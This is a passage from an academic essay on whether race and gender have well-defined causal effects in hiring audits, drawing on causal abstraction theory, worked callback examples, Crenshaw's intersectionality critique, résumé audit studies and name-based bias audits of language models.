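With only one outcome, such as a single firm's rating, each column contains one number, so every feature must have the same effect per unit of weight. An auditor could always satisfy this condition by weighting each feature in proportion to its effect on that firm's rating. But the score would then measure the firm's prejudices rather than the applicant's gender, and a different firm would require a different score.

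Averaging over many individuals can also fail to preserve causal relations. *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (Luo, Sun and Zhang, 2026) studies measurements that pool genetic material from many cells. It proves that pooling reliably preserves causal relations only if the aggregate is a weighted sum and the equations for individual cells are linear. Suppose, for example, that the effect is the square of the cause. Two cells with values 1 and 3 have the same average cause as two cells with values 2 and 2, but the average effect is 5 for the first pair and 4 for the second. The paper also examines four pooled and four single-cell datasets and finds that the estimated relations between genes were nonlinear in both kinds.

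An audit that averages callbacks over many applicants avoids this problem if gender has two values, because a straight line can pass through any two points. The problem returns with a graded measure, such as how feminine a name sounds.

Graded measures can also mislead. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) shows that a larger dose of an aggregate can appear harmful even if every component is beneficial. Suppose each unit of mathematics training adds 10 points to a test score and each unit of typing training adds 1. If everyone with one unit of training took mathematics and everyone with two units took typing, the first group gains 10 points and the second gains 2. The second unit then appears to lower the score by 8 points, because the comparison also replaces mathematics with typing. Comparing résumés by their number of feminine features could go wrong in the same way. The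 paper proposes estimates that avoid such comparisons, even when researchers have no data on the separate components.

### One aggregate for each feature

These definitions lead to three conditions for an audit: each low-level feature contributes to at most one aggregate, all feature settings that give an aggregate the same value have the same downstream effect, and the auditor specifies which interventions are allowed.

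The high-level model inherits modularity from a modular low-level model when its attributes depend on separate groups of features. If gender depends on one group and qualification on another, an auditor can choose any values for the first group without restricting the second, and can therefore set any combination of gender and qualification.

Membership of a women's engineering society counts towards both gender and qualification. If it is the only feature on a résumé that bears on either, adding it changes the applicant's classification from unqualified man to qualified woman, so an auditor cannot vary gender while holding qualification fixed.

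Adding features solves only part of the problem. Suppose an applicant counts as a woman if she has a feminine name or belongs to the society, and as qualified if he or she has a certificate or belongs to the society. All four combinations of gender and qualification are now possible. But the model has the same structure as one that Beckers and Halpern use to show how an abstraction can fail. Removing the membership from every résumé leaves all four combinations possible, so it counts as no intervention at the high level. The high-level model therefore predicts no change, but if half the applicants have each feature, independently of the others, the share of unqualified men rises from one in eight to one in four.

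Beckers and Halpern's examples suggest two remedies. The auditor can combine the overlapping aggregates into one variable, or allow only interventions that hold the shared feature fixed, for instance by using only résumés without the membership. The auditor may also be able to split the feature. Membership in a women's engineering society has two parts, belonging to an engineering society and that society being for women. The auditor can vary the second part by substituting a general engineering society, as long as employers regard the two societies as equally good evidence of skill.

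An auditor can often split first names such as Lakisha, which suggest both race and gender, in the same way. So whether a feature belongs to more than one aggregate depends partly on how finely the auditor describes it.

Some variables are linked by arithmetic, and no finer description can separate them. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, consider the hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else. These must add up to 24, so a person who works less must do more of something else. This makes it impossible to isolate how working less affects health.

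### The same effect for every setting

The employer in the earlier example calls back 12 percent of applications from Andrew and 9 percent of those from Anne. Suppose that both attended a mixed college, and that Anne's rate falls to 5 percent if she attended an equally good women's college instead. If the alignment counts both versions of Anne as women, changing the applicant's gender from man to woman lowers the callback rate by either 3 or 7 percentage points, depending on her college. The category "woman" therefore has no single callback rate, just as a medium cholesterol total had no single risk.

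Exactly equal effects would be a coincidence unless something produced them. Methods for inferring causes from data usually assume *faithfulness*, which means that every statistical independence comes from the structure of the causal graph rather than from numbers that happen to match exactly. Spirtes and Scheines note that this assumption rules out the second version of their cholesterol example, where total cholesterol has a single effect on heart disease only because two risks happen to be equal. They weaken the assumption to allow such cases. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt similarly report that almost all systems have no causal variables coarser than their effect-based classes.

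A decision maker's procedure can give us a reason to expect equal effects. For example, a firm might sort applications into one pile for men and another for women, then apply a different cut-off to each pile. Any feature that moves an application from one pile to the other then has the same effect, because the firm uses the feature only for sorting. We have no such reason to expect equal effects if an employer reacts separately to names, colleges and hobbies.

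Keeping the features uncompressed avoids the ambiguity. *From Local to Cluster* (2026) groups variables into clusters but keeps the value of every variable, and defines the effect of a cluster as the effect of setting all its variables at once. For gender, this would give the effect of a particular combination of name, college and style of dress. This effect is well defined, but it is the effect of a whole profile. Recovering an effect of gender requires specifying how often each profile occurs under the intervention, which is why *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) calls for an explicit distribution over the components of an aggregate.

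### Which changes count as interventions

Without a list of permitted interventions, even the direction of causation can be unclear. Janzing and Garrido Mejia show this with four variables and two equations:

Y<sub>1</sub> = X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> = Y<sub>2</sub>.

Adding 2 to X<sub>1</sub> also adds 2 to Y<sub>1</sub>, so the average of the two X variables and the average of the two Y variables both rise by 1. Adding 2 to Y<sub>1</sub> raises only the Y average. Someone who can change only X<sub>1</sub> and Y<sub>1</sub> will conclude that the X average causes the Y average. But someone who can change only X<sub>2</sub> and Y<sub>2</sub> will conclude the opposite, because adding 2 to Y<sub>2</sub> raises both averages and adding 2 to X<sub>2</sub> raises only the X average. Both have described their experiments correctly, so there is no causal direction between the averages until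 someone specifies which variables can be changed.

Gender and career could be related in this way. Suppose gender includes schooling and dress, and career includes subjects studied and profession. Suppose also that attending a girls' school influences which subjects a person studies, and that entering a profession influences how a person dresses. An experiment that changes schooling will then suggest that gender affects career, while one that changes profession will suggest that career affects gender.

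A résumé audit avoids this particular problem because the auditor writes every line, so no line on the page causes another. The auditor still has to decide which edits count as changes of gender, and has to do so before seeing the results. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, prove that several reasonable-looking rules for matching real actions to interventions in a model make the model impossible to refute. The rules are:

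- If an action has exactly the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- An action that creates statistical dependencies that the model excludes does not count as an intervention.

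Together, these rules imply that an action that changes anything counts as an intervention only if its result matches the model's prediction. Any model that fits the pre-experiment data then passes every test. An auditor would reason in this circular way if they found that changing the college has a different effect from changing the name and concluded that changing the college was never a real change of gender.

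Jørgensen and his co-authors avoid the circularity by giving up one rule or another. For example, one can require every action to correspond to a *perfect* intervention, which makes a variable independent of its usual causes. They show that experiments can refute a model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease under that restriction.

### Definition and fact

An auditor defines which features contribute to gender, which contribute to qualification, and which edits count as changing each of them. A theory of gender can support or undermine these definitions, but an employer's behaviour cannot show them to be false. Whether different ways of being a woman have the same effect, however, is a fact about the employer or the AI system. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the structural properties of an alignment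 and its consistency. The consistency requirement can be used to derive a measure of how far a high-level model is from being a valid abstraction.

The definitions affect which changes must have equal effects. An auditor who permits only changes between common first names needs equal effects only among those names, and is more likely to find them. The result is an effect of gender as first names convey it. Including colleges, hobbies and dress brings the aggregate closer to what people ordinarily mean by gender, but the effect of each added feature may differ from the rest.

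## What can be said when the features have different effects

An invented example will help to show what an auditor can still report when the features that make up gender have different effects. Each résumé carries three cues, and each cue is 0 or 1. N is 1 if the first name is feminine, P is 1 if the pronouns are "she" and "her", and C is 1 if the applicant's sports club is a women's club. The auditor counts an applicant as a woman if at least two cues are 1. The firm calls back 30 − 2N − P − 6C percent of applicants, which gives eight rates:

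| Men's feminine cues | Callback | Women's feminine cues | Callback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | Name and pronouns | 27% |
| Name | 28% | Name and club | 22% |
| Pronouns | 29% | Pronouns and club | 23% |
| Club | 24% | All three | 21% |

The rule of two is crude, but like many theories of gender, it makes no single feature necessary or sufficient. Gender has no single effect on this firm's callbacks, because the difference depends on which cues the woman and the man each have. The woman's rate minus the man's ranges from −9 percentage points (she has all three cues and he has none) to +3 (she has the name and pronouns and he has only the club).

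An audit that changes only the name finds a drop of 2 points on every résumé. This correctly measures the effect of the name, but under this definition, changing the name changes the applicant's gender only if exactly one of the other two cues is feminine. In the other half of the possible cases, gender stays the same, because the applicant is a man in both versions if neither cue is feminine and a woman in both if both are.

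### Approximate abstraction

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, argue that high-level models in science are generally only approximate. Their main example is a model of El Niño that replaces detailed maps of wind and sea temperature in the Pacific with a few coarse states and predicts well but imperfectly. The test of causal consistency requires its two routes to give the same result. Beckers and his co-authors instead measure the distance between the two results for each permitted intervention and take the largest distance as the model's error, which is zero for an exact abstraction.

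Mossé and colleagues use a similar definition in their later manuscript. An alignment τ is approximately consistent, with tolerance ε, if

D(τ(P<sub>low</sub>(I)), P<sub>high</sub>(τ(I))) < ε for every intervention I,

where D is a distance between probability distributions. One option they mention is total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A callback either happens or doesn't, so here the distance is just the difference between two callback rates.

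A model with two values for gender has to predict one rate for all men and one for all women. The men's rates range from 24 to 30 percent, so the prediction with the smallest maximum error is 27 percent, which is off by 3 points at either end. The best prediction for women is 24 percent, which is also off by up to 3 points. In this model, the effect of gender is 24 − 27 = −3 points.

Whether an error of 3 points is small depends on the alternatives. A model that predicts 25.5 percent for everyone is wrong by at most 4.5 points, so including gender improves the predictions only modestly. A model that uses only the club predicts 28.5 percent without a women's club and 22.5 percent with one, and is wrong by at most 1.5 points. The club therefore predicts this firm's behaviour much better than gender, as the auditor defines it, does.

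If the tolerance allows each callback rate to be wrong by 3 points, the difference between two rates can be wrong by 6. An estimated effect of −3 could then be a true effect of anywhere from −9 to +3. The estimate is certain to have the right sign only if its size is more than twice the error allowed in each rate. An auditor might accept an error of 3 points because callback rates are around 25 percent, but still be unable to tell whether a particular change from man to woman helps or harms the applicant.

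In their 2025 draft, Mossé and colleagues applied the tolerance to effects instead of rates. An alignment counted as approximately consistent if the average effect was very close to almost all the individual effects. In the example, the average difference across the 16 pairs of a man's and a woman's profile is −4.5 points. Only five of the differences are within 2 points of that average, so the alignment fails any strict version of this test. An advantage of the draft's version is that it tests the quantity an auditor wants to report. Its weakness is that "almost all" allows exceptions, who could be the people the firm treats worst.

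Beckers and his co-authors deliberately leave the choice of distance open because researchers care about different errors. One researcher may ignore errors about height, and another may ignore errors about gender. Their paper also describes a measure that limits the probability of a serious error and disregards small ones. Mossé and colleagues add that a theory meant to apply in many settings may need a looser tolerance than one about a single setting. They think that whether an alignment is consistent *enough* is partly a moral question.

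### Spreading an intervention over the cues

The worst case can involve an intervention that nobody would carry out. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F. Superheating one corner and freezing the rest could in principle achieve this, but a heater with a fan will probably warm the room evenly. They therefore let the modeller assign a probability to each low-level way of carrying out a high-level intervention, called an intervention distribution, and average the errors using those probabilities as weights.

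This average can make a poor model look good. If nearly every intervention produces either a man with no feminine cues or a woman with all three, a model that predicts 30 percent for men and 21 percent for women has almost no average error. But it is still wrong by 6 points about a woman who has a feminine name and pronouns but no women's club.

*Lost in Aggregation* makes such a distribution part of the definition of an aggregate's effect, and argues that every causal claim about an aggregate presupposes one, usually an unstated one. The distribution has to respect the definition of the aggregate, so an intervention that makes someone a woman can use only profiles that count as women. The intervention also has to set the components independently of their usual causes, which an auditor who writes the résumés does automatically.

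The paper works with linear effects and components that vary continuously. If β<sub>j</sub> is the effect of component j, and d<sub>j</sub> is how far that component moves when the aggregate rises by one unit, the effect of the aggregate is

Σ<sub>j</sub> β<sub>j</sub>d<sub>j</sub>.

Suppose the three cues were graded, and a femininity score added them up. Raising the score by one unit would lower an applicant's rating by 2 points if only the name changed, 6 if only the club changed, and 3 if all three cues changed equally. If the club rose by two units while the name fell by one, the score would still rise by one unit, but the rating would fall by 10 points, more than it would for a one-unit change in any single cue.

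Similar arithmetic works for the original example with its two genders, because the callback formula simply adds up the cues. Let Δ<sub>N</sub> be the share of women with a feminine name minus the share of men with one, after the intervention, and define Δ<sub>P</sub> and Δ<sub>C</sub> in the same way. The effect of gender in percentage points is then

−2Δ<sub>N</sub> − Δ<sub>P</sub> − 6Δ<sub>C</sub>.

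The firm follows the same rule in the following three cases, but the effect changes with how the cues are distributed among women and men. If the four profiles within each gender are equally likely, each cue is feminine for three quarters of the women and one quarter of the men, so each Δ is 0.5 and the effect is −4.5. If every woman has all three feminine cues and every man has none, each Δ is 1 and the effect is −9. If every woman has a feminine name and pronouns but no women's club, and every man has the club but neither of the other feminine cues, Δ<sub>C</sub> is −1 and the effect is +3.

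The distribution does not matter if every component has the same effect per unit of weight, which is also the condition that makes an average consistent for a single outcome. *Lost in Aggregation* calls this proportional aggregation. A score that adds up the cues would meet this condition if each cue lowered the rate by 3 points. Gender with two values would still not have a single effect, because the rule of two does not record how many cues are present. Men would have rates of 30 or 27 percent and women 24 or 21, so the effect would always be negative but could range from −3 to −9 points.

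The paper mainly covers studies in which researchers cannot set the components directly and rely on an outside factor, called an instrument, that shifts them. It shows that the resulting estimate weights each component by how strongly the instrument moves it. A name swap works like an instrument that moves only one component, so for the femininity score it would yield an effect of −2 points per unit, regardless of the club's effect. Comparing estimates from different instruments is a useful check, but agreement between them does not prove that the components have equal effects, because two audits that vary only names would agree without testing the club's effect.

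### Four ways to report the effect

An auditor who knows all eight callback rates still has to decide what to report. Suppose that none of the men who apply to this firm has any feminine cues. Among the women, nine in ten have a feminine name and pronouns only, and one in ten also lists a women's club. Four possible reports are:

| Report | Effect of being a woman | Value judgment |
|---|---|---|
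| Average over profiles | −4.5 points | Every combination of cues counts equally, however rare |
| Average over applicants | −3.6 points | Every applicant counts equally, so small groups have little influence |
| Worst case | −9 points | The most heavily penalised combination decides |
| Range | −9 to +3 points | Every pair of profiles is a fair comparison, and none matters more than another |

The average over profiles depends on how the auditor describes the applicants, even though it looks neutral. If the auditor recorded two kinds of women's club instead of one, profiles with a club would make up a larger share of the list and the average would change, even if the firm treated both clubs alike.

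Weighting by applicants removes this dependence on the list, but makes the result depend on who applies. If half of the women listed a women's club, the gap would grow from 3.6 to 6 points without any change in the firm's behaviour. Women who expect to be penalised for the club might also leave it off their résumés, which would shrink the gap without making the firm any fairer. This average is a good measure of how much present applicants lose, but a poor measure of how the firm would treat someone who listed the club.

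The worst case avoids both problems, but it is sensitive to chance. In a real audit, each rate is an estimate from a limited number of résumés, and the largest of 16 estimated gaps tends to exceed the largest true gap. An auditor can reduce this problem by testing the most extreme pair again with new résumés.

Reporting the range conceals the least, but its upper end comes from an odd comparison, in which a man whose only feminine cue is membership in a women's club becomes a woman by gaining a feminine name and pronouns and leaving the club. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* calls a comparison incongruent when the aggregate rises by one unit but some component falls. Of the nine possible pairs of a man with one feminine cue and a woman with two, six are congruent and three are incongruent.

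If these profiles are equally common, the women's average is 3 points below the men's. The two callback averages allow this gap to be read either as the average of the six congruent differences (−1, −1, −2, −2, −6 and −6) or as the average of the three incongruent differences (−5, −7 and +3). The paper shows that the number of possible incongruent comparisons grows much faster than the number of congruent ones as components are added. It also reports a study of how after-school activities affect children's skills, in which some of the estimated effects put at least 30 to 40 percent of their weight on incongruent comparisons. Excluding these comparisons roughly doubled the estimates.

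An auditor could similarly restrict the range to pairs in which the woman has every feminine cue the man has and at least one more. Thirteen of the 16 pairs qualify, and their differences range from −9 to −1. The auditor can then report that adding enough feminine cues to turn a man's profile into a woman's always lowers the chance of a callback. For this firm, that finding is more informative than any single number, although it doesn't cover every change of gender.

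### Crenshaw's objection

Mossé and colleagues observe that averaging assumes that the average experience is what matters. They cite legal scholar Crenshaw's *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) as a reason to look instead at especially marginalised women. Crenshaw argued that American courts and many feminists treated White women's experience as the standard case of sex discrimination, and that of Black men or the most privileged Black people as the standard case of race discrimination. As a result, discrimination against Black women could go unnoticed.

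One of her cases is *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976). The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs when it dismissed workers by seniority. Five Black women sued. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women, all of them White, before 1964. It recommended joining the race claim to another lawsuit and refused to let the plaintiffs combine race and sex in a single claim.

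Crenshaw criticizes the practice of judging a group by its most privileged members. Averaging over applicants is a different practice, but it has a similar result when the privileged members are the majority. Suppose the club in the example is for Black women, and the women who don't list it are White. Compared with a man who has no feminine cues, the White women lose 3 points and the Black women lose 9. The average loss is 3.6 points, which is close to the White women's figure.

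Crenshaw also describes a legal analogue of causal consistency. On the view she attributes to antidiscrimination law, a discriminator treats everyone in a race or sex category alike, so large differences within the category suggest that it does not face discrimination or that its members' interests conflict. An auditor would make the same mistake by concluding from unequal cue effects that gender does not affect a firm's decisions.

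Mossé and colleagues suggest that someone persuaded by Crenshaw might define the effect of gender as the maximum of the low-level effects, or as their geometric mean. The maximum fits her concern better, but it reflects the effect on the women this firm penalises most, who may not be marginalised elsewhere and could, for example, be members of an expensive rowing club. The geometric mean is a strange choice. It is not a real number in the example, where 15 of the 16 effects are negative and one is positive. Even when all the effects are losses, it gives less weight to large ones than an ordinary average does. For losses of 1 and 9 points, the geometric mean is 3 and the ordinary average is 5. Taking the geometric mean of callback rates instead would give more weight to the people with the lowest rates, which is presumably the intention.

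Crenshaw writes that discrimination against Black women can resemble discrimination against White women, resemble discrimination against Black men, combine the two, or be specific to Black women. Telling these patterns apart requires separate results for each group, so no single number is enough.

### Finer categories

If a category combines people whom a firm treats very differently, the auditor can divide it. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) recommends this when a researcher finds exact consistency too strict, since a coarse category may discard important information. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* offers a statistical test for this loss of information. The test compares average outcomes among profiles with the same aggregate value and adjusts for the number of comparisons.

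Mossé and colleagues discuss a variable with four values: gender-conforming man, gender-nonconforming man, gender-conforming woman and gender-nonconforming woman. They note that if firms treat conforming and nonconforming men very differently, a model that omits this distinction will not be very consistent.

Dividing both genders by club membership works well in the invented case. The best predictions are 29 percent for men without a women's club, 24 for men with one, 27 for women without one and 22 for women with one. The largest error falls from 3 points to 1. Being a woman lowers the best prediction by 2 points whether or not the applicant lists the club, and the difference for every individual pair with the same club status is within 1 point of that.

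The new comparison is more accurate, but it shrinks the effect of gender from −4.5 to −2 points because it holds fixed the club, the cue that this firm penalises most. A firm could cite the smaller figure in its defence, even though the auditor originally counted the club as part of gender. The four-value model also contains the larger contrast, a gap of 7 points between men without the club and women with it, but the auditor has to choose to report it.

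Finer categories also need more data. Suppose an auditor sends 4,000 résumés and callback rates are around 25 percent. With two groups of 2,000, the 95 percent margin of error for the gap between them is about 2.7 points. With four equal groups, the margin for the gap between any two is about 3.8 points, and with eight it is about 5.4. A 2-point effect would be hard to detect in any of these designs, and a 4.5-point effect would be hard to detect with eight groups.

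Crenshaw describes *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, in which a Black woman claimed that her employer discriminated in promotions. The court would not let her represent all women or all Black employees, so she could use statistics only about Black women. There were so few Black women that promoting two of them to supervisory positions would have brought their share up to the expected level, and the court would not infer discrimination from such a small shortfall. Moore needed statistics for the broad categories as well as the narrow one, which is a reason for auditors to report results for both.

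Sample size is less of an obstacle in an audit of a language model, because the auditor can easily generate thousands of applications. But the number of profiles grows quickly with the number of cues. Ten cues with two values each give 1,024 profiles, and a causal model with a separate category for each profile would no longer have a variable for gender.

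## Whether different cues to race or gender have the same effect

The invented firm in the last example penalised a women's club three times as heavily as a feminine name. To find out whether real employers and AI systems respond as unevenly, researchers have to convey the same attribute in several ways and compare the results.

Suppose that replacing a White-sounding name with Bria lowers an applicant's chances by 2 percentage points, while listing a Black students' association lowers them by 5. Race may then have no single effect on this employer's decisions, so an alignment covering both features would not be causally consistent. But the effects could also differ because Bria is a weak cue, since fewer than 30 percent of respondents in the survey Rose cited associated the name with being Black. The employer could also take the association as a sign of political activism.

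An auditor can check these explanations separately. If 30 percent of employers recognise Bria as a Black name, all employers understand the association, and they respond only to the race they perceive, the name should have 30 percent of the association's effect, or 1.5 points, which is close to the 2 points observed. To measure a penalty for activism, the auditor can list a similar political association that has no link to race. Any difference between the cues that remains after both checks is evidence against consistency.

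### Names within the same group

Bertrand and Mullainathan used nine first names for each combination of race and sex, and callback rates varied widely within each group. Among African-American women's names, the rates ran from 2.2 percent for Aisha to 9.6 percent for Ebony. Among White women's names, they ran from 7.9 percent for Emily to 13.1 percent for Kristen and Carrie. An audit that used only the names Emily and Ebony would have found an advantage for the African-American name.

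Much of this variation could be due to chance, because only about 200 résumés carried each woman's name and about 70 carried each man's. With 70 résumés and a true callback rate of 9 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is almost 7 points in either direction, so even the range from Todd (5.9 percent) to Brad (15.9 percent) would not be surprising. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested the hypothesis that all the names in a group had the same effect, and could reject it only for African-American women.

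They also tested whether employers were reacting to social background. Using birth records, they calculated the share of babies with each name whose mothers had finished high school. The average was 92 percent for the White names, 67 percent for the African-American men's names and 61 percent for the African-American women's names. If employers were penalising a poor background, names with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks than other names in the same group. The correlation between mothers' education and callbacks was negative in all four groups, but it was not statistically significant in any of them.

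*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports a much larger experiment. The researchers sent about 84,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, using 19 first names for each combination of race and sex. Employers contacted 25.1 percent of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0 percent of those with distinctively Black names. Although each first name appeared on roughly 1,100 applications, the researchers found no statistically significant differences in contact rates among first names of the same race and sex, or among surnames of the same race. They concluded that the main effect of a distinctive name is to convey race and gender.

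This is good evidence for consistency among distinctive names. It doesn't extend to other names, because the researchers chose first names that belonged to one race more than 90 percent of the time. The margin of error for a single name is about 2.5 points, larger than the racial gap. A joint test of all the names can detect smaller differences than that, but it could still have missed some variation between names.

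### Weak names and class signals

Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 people recruited online which race or ethnicity they associated with various names. The survey covered 200 first names, and Gaddis randomly varied whether respondents saw a surname and which kind.

Gaddis separated race from class by using names such as DaQuan and Jabari. In New York birth records, about 92 percent of the children with each name had Black mothers, but 57 percent of the mothers who chose Jabari had at least some college education, compared with 13 percent of those who chose DaQuan. Respondents recognised 92 percent of the survey's Black names in the lowest quarter of mothers' education as Black, but only 60 percent of those in the highest quarter. Recognition also varied with the surname, from 82.5 percent with a mostly Black surname to 66.5 percent with a mostly White one.

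Differences in how often names are recognised as Black can look like a failure of consistency. Suppose an employer penalises applicants by 5 points if it takes them to be Black, and treats all others alike. If it recognises names as often as Gaddis's respondents did, the names in the lowest quarter will show a gap of 4.6 points and those in the highest quarter a gap of 3.0. Dividing each gap by its recognition rate gives 5 points. If the results still differed after this correction, differences in recognition could not be the whole explanation.

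Three teams studied how employers respond to degrees from for-profit colleges, at similar times and in many of the same cities, but reached different conclusions about racial discrimination. Darolia and colleagues found no discrimination, but they had paired Black surnames with generic or White first names, which may be a weak cue to race. Gaddis thinks the choice of names could explain the disagreement, though the studies also differed in other ways.

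Bertrand and Mullainathan's data do not support recognition or class as an explanation for the pattern. If employers often failed to recognise the Black names favoured by educated mothers as Black, or if they penalised low social class, those names should have received more callbacks. They tended to receive fewer, but with so few names in each group, the correlations are too imprecise to rule out either explanation.

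Later research confirmed that names affect beliefs about class. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, combined five surveys with 11,530 respondents and 1,000 full names. Respondents thought people with Black names had less education and lower incomes than people with White or Asian names, and that people with Hispanic names had the least of both. In the survey with the most names, the class ratings of most White names overlapped little with those of most Black names. An auditor who wants Black and White names that suggest the same class would therefore have to use unusual ones.

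Stating an applicant's education does not fully solve this problem. In one of the surveys, 1,858 respondents learned that a person had a high school diploma, a degree from a public university or a degree from an Ivy League university. They still assigned people with Black names to a lower class than people with White names and the same qualification. This difference persisted for Ivy League graduates, though it was much smaller.

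Whether the class signal in a name counts as extra information depends on what one takes race to be. Crabtree and colleagues expect some researchers to regard the signal as "a feature, not a bug", because associating Black people with poverty is one of the ways racial discrimination works. For these researchers, controlling for class would remove part of the effect under study. They expect others to regard the name as a poor proxy for race and look for names matched on class. In terms of causal abstraction, the two groups align race with different lower-level features.

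An experiment can show how much class contributes under either alignment. Crabtree and colleagues suggest pairing every racially distinctive name with every level of a separate class cue, such as education or income. If the racial gap shrinks when both applicants clearly come from wealthy families, beliefs about class were producing some of it. They caution that their surveys asked directly about class, whereas recruiters may not think about it when they read a name. Butler and Homola's *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names* used an audit with many aliases to test whether people were responding to anything other than race. Crabtree and colleagues count it among the studies suggesting that class signals did not influence the people audited.

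### Gender cues in different occupations

Much of the known variation in gender audits comes from differences between occupations. Galos and Coppock (2023) reanalysed more than 70 hiring audits from over 26 countries. *Gender equity in hiring* reports that they found women at a disadvantage in male-dominated occupations, which tend to pay more, and at an advantage in female-dominated ones.

In *Gender discrimination in hiring*, Ahmed, Granberg and Khanna (2021) sent more than 3,200 job applications to Swedish employers in 15 occupations. Women's positive response rate was almost 5 percentage points higher than men's, but the difference came from female-dominated occupations, where men were about half as likely as women to receive a positive response. They found no significant difference in male-dominated or mixed occupations. J-PAL, a research centre that runs and summarises social experiments,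 reports that the American study by Kline, Rose and Walters found no significant overall gap between men and women, although some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

These results show that the effect of gender depends on the job. A high-level model can include this by adding a variable for the share of women in the occupation, just as it can include qualifications. The results do not show that different cues to gender have different effects, because the change of gender was similar in every occupation. To test that, an auditor would have to vary names, pronouns and clubs within one occupation.

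Kline, Rose and Walters randomly listed an LGBTQ club on one tenth of the résumés and, as a control, a political or academic club on another tenth. Comparing the two groups separates employers' response to an applicant's apparent sexual orientation from their response to club membership in general. They also added pronouns to a tenth of the résumés; half of these pronouns were "they/them" and the rest matched the applicant's name. Neither the LGBTQ clubs nor the gender-neutral pronouns had a statistically significant effect on whether employers made contact.

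*gender.neutral@work.de* reports experiments in Germany that used a different cue, the form of address applicants asked for, and produced a different result. The odds that participants would hire an applicant were 39 percent lower if the applicant asked for gender-neutral address than if the applicant asked for masculine address. They were 37 percent lower if the applicant asked for feminine address.

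The request also affected whether participants thought an applicant was trans. They assumed this of 41 percent of the applicants who asked for feminine address and 21 percent of those who asked for masculine address. The penalty for a feminine request may therefore combine a response to women with a response to people thought to be trans. Comparing these applicants with women whose names alone conveyed their gender would help separate the two.

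### Tolbert's argument from instability

If the effects of race and gender vary so much between firms and occupations, general claims about them may be a mistake. *Restricted Racial Realism* (Tolbert, 2025) argues this for race. Tolbert holds that a real kind must be stable, and that race can appear stable within the limited setting of a particular research programme but lacks "border crossing" stability, which would hold across a wide range of settings.

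An effect that varies between settings is different from one that varies between cues. Suppose one firm penalises every way of being Black by 3 points and another rewards each of them by 3 points. The effect of race is well defined in both firms, although no general claim about its direction is true. Conversely, every firm in a country might penalise a dialect by 6 points and a name by 1. These effects would be stable across firms, but race would still have no single effect if both features belonged to it. Tolbert's argument therefore limits how widely an auditor can generalise, but does not imply that the effect is undefined within a single firm.

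The hiring evidence partly supports Tolbert. Kline, Rose and Walters found that the fifth of firms with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts lost by Black applicants, so the average gap of 2 points describes most individual firms poorly. But each firm's gap persisted over time and across locations, so a claim about a named employer can be stable even if a claim about employers in general is not. Industry explained about half of the variation in gaps between firms.

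One could also reply that an effect can vary in a regular way. Galos and Coppock's pattern covers many countries, even though the effect reverses direction between occupations. Tolbert could answer that the regularity concerns the match between gender and occupation, so gender by itself explains little. This is a fair point about broad explanations, and it gets stronger the more background variables a claim needs. It matters less for an audit of one hiring system, which needs only the restricted stability that Tolbert accepts.

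### Audits of language models by name

Early audits of language models used several kinds of cue but seldom compared them. Tamkin and colleagues (2023) explicitly stated people's demographic characteristics and varied them across 70 decision scenarios. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used dialect as the only cue to race and found that models made racist decisions, as *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) notes in its review of such audits. Gaebler and colleagues (2024) remarked that it is hard to define a change in a model's perception of race in isolation. This problem affects the cues to different degrees, because a label adds one word to the text while a change of dialect rewrites all of it.

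Audits that vary only names have reached conflicting conclusions. The same review describes one audit, using 42 prompt templates, in which models gave worse advice when prompts used names associated with women and racial minorities. Another audit, using 750,000 prompts, found that hiring and salary recommendations favoured names that sounded White and female.

Differences between models may explain part of the conflict. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave the same test to 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in their names, which were distinctively Black or distinctively White.

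GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced candidates with White names 2.12 points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models in the gender test favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

This reversal shows that the effect of a name depends on the model, so an auditor has to test each system separately. It does not show that consistency fails within any model. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training caused the change, but their evidence about 2023 comes from a single model. Models of similar age also differed. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, showed no significant gap.

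The effect of changing the name varied more across individual pairs than these averages show. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent. Its average gap implies that about 2,180 of these decisions favoured the Black name and about 1,460 favoured the White name. Gao and colleagues set the model to give deterministic answers, so the names must have made the difference, alone or in combination with the posting. For this model, changing a White name to a Black one therefore often had the opposite effect from the average.

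The model may be sensitive to names for reasons unrelated to race. An auditor could test this by adding pairs in which both candidates have Black names or both have White names. If these pairs produced different answers almost as often as the pairs that differ in race, most of the disagreements would be weak evidence about race, even though the 3-point average gap would remain. If they rarely did, the mixed results would be stronger evidence that different changes of race have different effects.

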